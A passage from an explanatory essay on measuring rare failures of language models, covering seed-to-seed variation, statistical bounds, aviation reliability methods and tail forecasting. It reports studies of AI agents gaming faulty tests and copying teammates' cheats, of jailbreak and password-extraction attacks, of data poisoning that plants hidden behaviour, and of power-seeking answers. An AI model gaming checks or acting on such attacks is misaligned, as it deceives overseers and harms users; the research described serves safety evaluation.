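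Ordinary fine-tuning can have similarly uneven effects. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that changing the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task did not produce strong runs with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Some changes to training may therefore matter little.

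The most detailed evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 models with a billion weights each. They used 25 collections of pre-training data, three pre-training seeds for each and two seeds for the safety training that followed. They then measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each model and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise:

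| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pre-training run | 0.984 |
| Pre-training data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

If we treat each model's pattern of weaknesses as a sum of independent parts, about 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all the models, which had the same kind of safety training. The pre-training run accounts for another 17%, and the choice of data for only 3%. The automated judge missed many refusals, but two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand and found the same kind of gap between runs.

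Even reusing the same seed did not reproduce a run. Models from two new runs with the original seed correlated with the original models, and with each other, at an average of only 0.844. Small differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic are enough to change the course of training and the resulting model's weaknesses, whereas such small disturbances hardly affect the pressure of a gas.

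### Random and systematic failures

A model can also give different answers when someone asks it the same question twice, because it chooses its words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this randomness. They kept each model fixed, usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, and used the formula

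error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Suppose a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that fails 10% of the time on every question has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance. A model that always fails on the same 10% of questions has the same error, all of it from bias.

The 2025 frontier models in the study failed more randomly when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to err more randomly on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy.

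Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is plausible for tasks like theirs, which had clear targets. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective. Random failures can also be dangerous. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts at the same request, 99.9% of its error counts as random under this formula.

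Combining several answers from one model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. An error that is systematic in one network can still be random across seeds. An image-recognition network that gets Jordan's first photograph wrong will normally get it wrong every time, although 36.2% of the networks trained by the same recipe get it right. Repeated attempts by one model therefore cannot show how a model from another training run would behave.

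### What tests of one model can show

On this evidence, loss and average accuracy on ordinary inputs are close to self-averaging. This is not true of individual answers, accuracy under distribution shift, skills near the point where models begin to acquire them, or the pattern of prompts that defeats a model's safeguards. Strict self-averaging also requires the differences between runs to vanish as networks grow. Few researchers can test this, because training large networks repeatedly takes so much computation. Each of ten runs of a model with seven billion weights took about 15,000 hours of processor time. In the jailbreak experiments, sharing a pre-training run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion, so there is no clear sign that the differences are disappearing.

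The recipe affects the average rate at which jailbreaks succeed more than it affects the pattern. The choice of pre-training data accounted for about 49% of the variation in this rate between models, the pre-training run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. But one model still gives a poor estimate of its recipe's average rate, because models typically differed from that rate by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time.

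With three pre-training runs, the typical error fell to 2.0 points, as the square-root rule predicts. Testing the same model on more prompts would not have reduced the error, because it comes from having only one run. Extensive tests can therefore establish a good deal about the model a company releases, but a model retrained from scratch needs its own tests, even if the data and methods are the same.

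## Does a predictable average limit how often rare failures occur?

A predictable average only very weakly limits how often rare failures occur, even for the exact model a company has tested. The limit comes from Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity that can't be negative. If its average is *m*, the share of cases in which it reaches or exceeds a positive value *a* is at most *m*/*a*, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above *m*.

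For example, if a language model's average loss is 2, the inequality allows up to a tenth of all tokens to have a loss of 20 or more. At a loss of 20, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 2 in a billion. Real models make such bad predictions far less often, but we know this from looking at their individual predictions, not from the average.

A failure rate is also an average. If a model fails on 0.1% of requests and receives a billion requests a day, it fails a million times a day. The average doesn't limit how severe those failures are, because a misspelt name and advice to take a fatal dose each count as one failure.

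### Two models with the same average

Weighting each failure by the harm it does seems like an obvious improvement. Let a small mistake count as one unit of harm, and compare two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from each failure | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| How often it fails | 1 use in 1,000 | 1 use in a billion |
| Average harm per use | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Failures in a billion uses | about 1,000,000 | about 1 |
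| Chance of a failure in 10,000 tests | over 99.99% | 0.001% |

If the average harm is 0.001, Markov's inequality implies that at most one use in a billion can do a million or more units of harm. Model B reaches this limit exactly, so proving a lower limit requires knowing more than the average.

The average is also hard to measure. In 10,000 tests, model A would fail about ten times, and its measured average harm would be close to the true 0.001. Model B would almost certainly not fail at all, so its measured average would be zero and it would look safer. Testers would have to observe some of model B's disasters to estimate its true average.

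### A millionth of a nat

A rare behaviour has little effect on the average loss. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a behaviour raises the loss on a token by 10 nats, the model gives that token about 22,000 times less probability than it otherwise would. If this happens on one token in ten million, the average loss rises by a millionth of a nat.

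A behaviour that occurs in only one token in ten million can still affect many answers. If answers are 500 tokens long and each affected answer contains one such token, the behaviour appears in one answer in 20,000, which is 50,000 answers a day for a system that produces a billion.

As with three-digit addition, even a very good loss forecast is far too coarse to detect this change. Marin predicted the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but on a loss of 2, an error of that size is 4,000 times as large as the change. *InfoLaw* (2026) describes a scaling law that accounts for data quality and repetition, and reports an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96% on model sizes and data mixtures outside the fit.

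Random variation between training runs changes the loss by much more than a millionth of a nat, so better forecasting methods would not remove the problem. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a typical spread in loss of 0.0027 between five runs, differing only in training seed, of a model with 50 million weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a spread of about 0.008 for a model with 300 million weights and a small dataset.

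If the loss on single tokens typically varies by about 3 nats, the square-root rule implies that a tester would need nine trillion tokens to measure even one finished model's loss with an error of a millionth of a nat. Chinchilla's whole training set had 1.4 trillion. By contrast, a tester who knew what to look for would need to check only about 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance of finding the behaviour at least once.

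*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if the model's loss on every one of those tokens had changed by 10 nats, its average training loss would have changed by only 0.000016 nats.

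The largest models in the experiment trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not protect them. The comparison with gases would have suggested that it would, because a few hundred unusual molecules affect a gas less as the tank gets bigger.

### What counting can do

Testers can learn more about rare failures by counting them directly. Suppose someone runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of n tests, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

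Running 3,000 tests without a failure supports a claim that the model fails less than 0.1% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure. A model that barely met that standard would still fail about once a day if people used it a billion times a day.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Most developers would then want to retrain the model to remove the fault, but retraining changes the model, so they have to start counting again from zero unless they have some other reason to trust the new version.

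### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Critical systems on airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

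Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check such a claim. A flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

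Removing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% after a handful of bugs were removed. But a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about three in a million billion inputs. At the same pace of improvement, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and the last one would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

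Bugs that often cause errors tend to be found first, so the ones that remain cause errors less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new bug, which may be worse than the old one.

Their paper includes a formula for what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose we regard all failure rates as equally plausible before testing. After a time t₀ without a failure, the chance of lasting a further time t is

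t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. The same formula applies to numbers of uses. If a model has passed 3,000 tests without a failure and people will use it a billion times on its first day, its chance of getting through that day without failing is about 3 in a million.

Someone with good prior reasons to trust a system can claim more than the test evidence alone supports, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester with 1,000 hours of evidence wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The tester essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

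A developer's good record could be one source of such confidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last ten models were all safe, that is 11/12, so the next model has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. This assumes that the new model closely resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it has new abilities.

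Language models are in some ways easier to test than flight computers. Butler and Finelli thought few projects could afford to test more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant computer, whereas AI companies can run many thousands of copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete ten billion hours of running in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the problem after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. They added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish, although others often quoted one.

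They also pointed out that once tests are easy to run in large numbers, it matters more whether the test equipment works and judges the results correctly. Suppose an automated judge raises a false alarm on one good answer in 10,000. In three billion tests it would raise 300,000 false alarms, and people would have to check every alarm to find any real failures. A judge that misses half of the real failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 6/n. Deciding whether a chatbot's long answer is harmful may well be harder than producing the answer.

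### Systems that fail together

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining less reliable parts. Suppose three programs vote on each decision, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot confirm that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in several billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test the system for a century and most likely see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

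In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written separately tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 0.1% of inputs, all among the hardest 1%, where each program independently fails a tenth of the time. Both then fail on 0.01% of inputs, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs.

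Language models also tend to share weaknesses, as the jailbreak experiments showed, so a developer who uses one model to check another can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

### A certificate for AI systems

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose adapting the aviation approach to high-risk AI. A regulator would first announce an acceptable failure probability and the range of variations a system must handle, such as glare on a camera lens. A tester would then take many inputs and try random variations of each one.

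For each variation, the tester records the highest confidence score the network gives any wrong answer. The tester fits a bell curve to these scores and uses it to calculate how often they would cross a dangerous threshold, then averages these rates over all the inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the regulator's limit.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured average by t or more is at most

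exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 1.5/t². For a margin of 0.001, the tester needs about 1.5 million tests. But if no failures occur, only about 3,000 tests are needed to support a limit of 0.001 on the failure rate.

The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality uses no information about how much the results vary. It has to hold even for a system that fails half the time, whose results have a variance of 1/4. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the variance is only about 0.001. But the inequality also works with scores, not just passes and failures, and it still applies when many tests fail.

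Levy and Perl acknowledge that such bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. Their example target is one failure in a billion with 99% confidence. They say developers can calculate the required number of tests in advance, but don't give the number. If the margin has to be as small as the target, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests, which would take 73 years at a billion tests a second. Zero-failure counting would need about 4.6 billion tests.

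The bell curve is a bigger concern than the margin because the tester uses it to estimate the odds of events that may never have occurred in the tests. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often failed a statistical check for a bell shape. The method still came close to the true rates at which language models gave stable answers, estimating 94.44% where the true rate was 94.61%, and 93.94% where it was 93.84%.

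That is impressive accuracy for systems that fail about 5% of the time, but the larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times a target failure rate of one in a billion. Good estimates of common failures are therefore little evidence that the method works for very rare ones.

Levy and Perl recognise that random sampling can miss a narrow region of inputs where a system fails catastrophically, so an unsafe system can pass certification. They present their main example, an automatic braking system, as an illustration, not a completed test. The more valuable part of the proposal may be that it makes regulators publicly state an acceptable level of risk before anyone sees the results.

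### What the tests have to represent

Zero-failure counting and Hoeffding's inequality both assume that the tests are independent random samples of the inputs the system will receive in use. If a tester makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 questions, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests would, for which the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%.

Small differences between test inputs and real ones can matter a great deal. Levy and Perl cite research in which slightly rewording harmful requests, without changing their meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another, so a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment.

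A tester can allow for some mismatch between the inputs in the tests and those in use. If no kind of input is more than 100 times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most 100 times the rate under test conditions, so the upper limit rises from 3/n to 300/n. But if people send inputs that could never have appeared in the tests, no such factor exists and the tests give no upper limit.

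People who want a model to fail can make the mismatch very large. Suppose a model passes three billion tests drawn from ordinary conversations. Someone then posts a prompt online that defeats its safeguards, and it works for all 10,000 people who try it the next day. If the model is used a billion times that day, its failure rate is at least one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit from the tests. The testers calculated that limit correctly, but the population of inputs then changed. This doesn't happen in a gas, because nothing steers the molecules toward weak points in the tank. Levy and Perl therefore restrict their certificate to accidental failures and exclude deliberate attacks.

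### Agents that copy one another

Copies of a model can also stop being independent if they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents received programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and would reject correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

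When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A tester who examined agents one at a time would have measured the 7% correctly but could not have predicted from it how agents would behave in a team.

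Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and nearly all of them were marked as rejected in the record, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission, but that they also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

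Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose to 30% within a few rounds.

In separate large teams whose shared record was empty, only two of 159 agents cheated. If agents in a network of 256 cheated independently at that rate, usually about three would cheat, and very rarely more than ten. A 30% share of the network would be about 77 agents.

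A simple model of contagion shows why a low failure rate for single agents may not keep failures rare in a network. Suppose each act of cheating leads, on average, to m more. If m is below 1, one act leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) acts in total, counting the first. That is two if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is above 1, a single act can spread through much of the network. A modest change in how often agents copy one another can therefore matter more than a large reduction in how often they start cheating on their own.

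Not all agents in the experiments behaved like this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents held the share of cheaters in the networks to 12%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results provide little evidence about how often an outbreak would start in real use.

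But some cheating began without any planted example. When Vaid told single agents in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without that sentence. Testers would have to consider details as small as that sentence when deciding whether their tests match the conditions of use.

### No known price for rare states

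In a gas, physicists can use the Boltzmann factor and large deviation theory to estimate how probable a rare state is from its energy or entropy, before anyone has seen it. Nobody has found a comparable rule for the failures of a neural network.

Loss can't replace energy in such a rule. Under the refit of Hoffmann's formula, more weights and data could remove only about 0.16 nats of Chinchilla's loss. Suppose one token in ten million comes from a certain kind of context. Markov's inequality then limits the excess loss in that context only to 1.6 million nats. An excess of 10 nats is already a very bad mistake, so we can learn essentially nothing from the average about how the model behaves there.

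Engineers can also learn about rare failures in a physical structure by overloading it. If a bridge holds much more weight than it will ever carry in use, they can trust it under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software usually has no measure of stress comparable to weight. It fails because of particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, not because some quantity became too large. A language model may refuse a hundred alarming requests and then comply with a mild one that has unusual wording.

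A language model gives an exact probability for any reply to any prompt. But finding how often the model will cause harm would require adding up these probabilities over every harmful reply and every prompt that people might send, and nobody can list them all.

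## Can rare failures be forecast without waiting to see them?

Testers can sometimes forecast a language model's rare failures before any occur, because they can measure how likely the model is to fail on each request. A model that refuses a request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. If these probabilities follow a regular pattern across a few hundred test requests, testers can extend the pattern to many more requests.

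### Measuring a failure that has not happened

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply shows some unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, the elicitation probability is 0.0001. A tester who sends the request once will almost certainly see a refusal, as they would with a request that works once in a trillion attempts.

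A tester can calculate the probability of one exact reply without seeing the model produce it, and the calculation takes a single run of the model. For example, if the reply has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the reply has a probability of one in ten billion. When many different replies would count as harmful, the tester has to sample replies to the same query and count the harmful ones, which is much slower.

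Most of the risk usually comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose that out of 1,000 queries, 990 each have a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting a failure, nine each have a one-in-a-million chance and one has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If people send each query once, the last one accounts for 99% of the expected failures. Many small probabilities can still add up. With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

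### Extending a straight line

To forecast the risk from n queries, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They first convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and can take any value, while p itself can't exceed 1.

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Suppose that among high scores, the share of queries scoring above t falls exponentially:

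S(t) ≈ e^(−(t − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants. The chance that all n queries score below t is (1 − S)ⁿ, or about exp(−nS(t)). This is the Gumbel distribution, one of only three forms that the distribution of a maximum can approach under fairly general conditions. Taking the logarithm of S gives a straight line,

ln S(t) = −(t − μ)/β.

One query in n scores above μ + β ln n, the score at which S is 1/n. Every tenfold increase in n therefore raises this score by a fixed amount. Since −ln p equals e^(−ψ), it also multiplies −ln p by a constant factor.

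For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that 1% of them have an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 0.1% have one above 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Reducing it by another third each time gives:

| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
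| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

The tester would probably see no failures among the 1,000 queries, but could forecast that a million queries will include one that causes a failure about 6.5% of the time. Multiplying the probability by 100 at each step would give 0.01, then 1, then 100, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

Small errors in the test noticeably change the forecast. If the figure for one query in 1,000 were half as large, the forecast for one in a million would be 0.026, and if it were twice as large, 0.136. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores, so a few unusual queries can move it a lot.

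### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. For each, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to obtain it. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the pre-trained-only version of each. They based each forecast on a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

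As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is the same as assuming that −ln p has a log-normal distribution. The table gives the typical factor by which each method missed, from errors averaged on a logarithmic scale:

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
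| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The straight line did better on all three, especially on the share of queries above a chosen probability. The bell curve fits the ordinary scores but gets the tail wrong, much as it did for sums that one enormous term can dominate.

A typical miss of 47-fold is still large. About 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Larger tests improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000.

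For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The straight line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the straight line overestimates more often than it underestimates, but developers relying on it would still underestimate the risk in about a third of cases.

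These tests used the probability of one exact reply. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, partly because many of the probabilities were already high and had less room to grow. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

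They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of developer instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When they averaged over several questions instead of treating each one separately, the two methods did about equally well.

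Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, because they needed to measure the true answer to check each forecast. They expect the method to work at much larger scales, since billions of queries are only a little further along a logarithmic axis. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and the line could bend anywhere beyond the measured range. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works under distribution shift or against attackers who adapt to the model.

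*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar, reliable forecasts for 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 ways. This was an easier test because the forecasts used 30% of the prompts to predict the other 70%, only about twice as many, and a random split would put some version of nearly every request in both groups.

### Prompts missing from the sample

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) reported a less favourable test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set only eight times as large.

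Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of these forecasting errors to noise, because the ten highest scores in a sample depend on luck. When the scores are plotted in the usual way, this noise makes forecasts too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Errors may also arise because the tail is curved. If scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, the forecast will be too low.

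Forecasts fail most seriously when the sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts came from a program that searched for ways to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has only a 13% chance of including at least one of these, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance. If the 44 include none, the line fitted to them describes only ordinary prompts. A better formula would not solve this, because scores on ordinary prompts may carry almost no information about scores on the program's prompts.

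They solve this by changing the model instead of the formula. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stood in for later use, then trained the model so that forecasts from the small set would match results on the large one. A safeguard discouraged the model from matching the forecast by becoming more dangerous. In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. It also cut the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training directly against leaks did.

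On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training, which barely changed the model, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But the training needs examples of the dangerous prompts, so it can't help with kinds that nobody has collected. Training against a score can also make the score a worse measure of danger. A model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score would miss it. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks, while the untrained version had leaked in 388.

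### A power law that comes from the tail

The single average in the last section gave us almost no information about rare cases, but a series of averages can give us much more. Researchers had found that when models make repeated attempts at a set of problems, the share still unsolved falls as a power of the number of attempts. The same was true of repeated attempts to get past models' safeguards. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is odd, because on any single problem the chance of repeated failure falls exponentially. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, but only a 0.003% chance of failing a hundred times in a row.

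The power law comes from a few problems with tiny success rates. Let p be the success rate on one problem and f(p) the density of problems with that rate. After k attempts, the average failure rate is

∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp.

When k is large, the model has solved nearly all the problems except those with small p, for which (1 − p)ᵏ is about e^(−pk). Suppose that near zero f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1), with C and b positive constants. Substituting u = pk gives

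C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du.

The integral no longer depends on k, so the failure rate falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues use −log of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare.

If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally common, b is 1, and making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of unsolved problems by a factor of 10. If b is 0.5, more of the problems have success rates near zero, and the same increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of only 3.2.

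Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions. If the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1). The aggregate law therefore contains information about the tail, because each value of k gives a different average, determined mostly by problems with success rates near or below 1/k. Cramér's theorem for gases similarly obtains the tail from the average of eᵏˣ at every k, rather than from a single average.

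The theory also explains why attacks on one model, Llama 3 8B, succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every harmful prompt in the set worked within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the curve.

For safeguards, this tail consists of the prompts the model resists best, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast the ones it resists worst. The exponent helps a developer predict how quickly a persistent attacker will get through the remaining refusals. Schaeffer and colleagues found a way to estimate it that takes less compute, by fitting a curve to the success rates on single attempts, including the number of problems on which every attempt failed. In simulations, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold. But 10,000 attempts reveal little about success rates far below one in 10,000, so a problem the model solves once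 in a billion attempts would look the same as one it can never solve.

### Making a rare output common

Another approach is to produce the rare event deliberately and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Suppose an output occurs for one input in a million under the normal distribution P. The tester draws inputs from another distribution, Q, under which it occurs for one input in ten, and gives each input x a weight of P(x)/Q(x). Averaging the weights of the inputs that produce the output gives its probability under P:

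probability = average over Q of [P(x)/Q(x) if the output occurs, otherwise 0].

If the weights are all about the same size, 1,000 draws will produce about 100 examples and an estimate accurate to within roughly 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million draws for the same accuracy.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared this with a method that doesn't require finding any examples. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of artificial input, such as strings of random English words. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, with a limit of about 65,000 runs of the model. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

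The importance sampling methods used gradients to find input tokens that made the target output more likely. One method adjusted each position in the input separately, and the other changed one token at a time while taking the rest of the input into account. The first did better on the smallest models and the second on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

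The alternative, called activation extrapolation, uses the signals inside the network just before it chooses a token. Wu and Hilton split each set of signals into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to estimate very small probabilities. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, as Boltzmann assumed for molecules about to collide, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

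Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than activation extrapolation, which was more accurate than ordinary sampling. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score was barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because some rare inputs are practically impossible to find. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output without an example of it.

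*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero, while the independence assumption tended to make activation extrapolation's estimates too high. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted every method's estimates using known true probabilities, which wouldn't be available for a real failure.

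Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the internal signals closest to producing the target token and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of those it kept. If each stage keeps a tenth of the signals, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method scored better than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could score better because its errors were usually overestimates. The best method therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would do more harm.

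All these experiments concerned one token, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could block a dangerous token. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens and often many actions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) covers longer replies to a fixed prompt. As the model writes, the method shifts computation towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to lead to the rare event, and it keeps track of their probabilities. Chemists use the same idea to simulate rare changes in molecules. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents more general methods for generating rare outputs, estimating their probabilities and calculating the errors. This research is still at an early stage, and finding the relevant prompts is a separate problem.

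### Estimates from the weights

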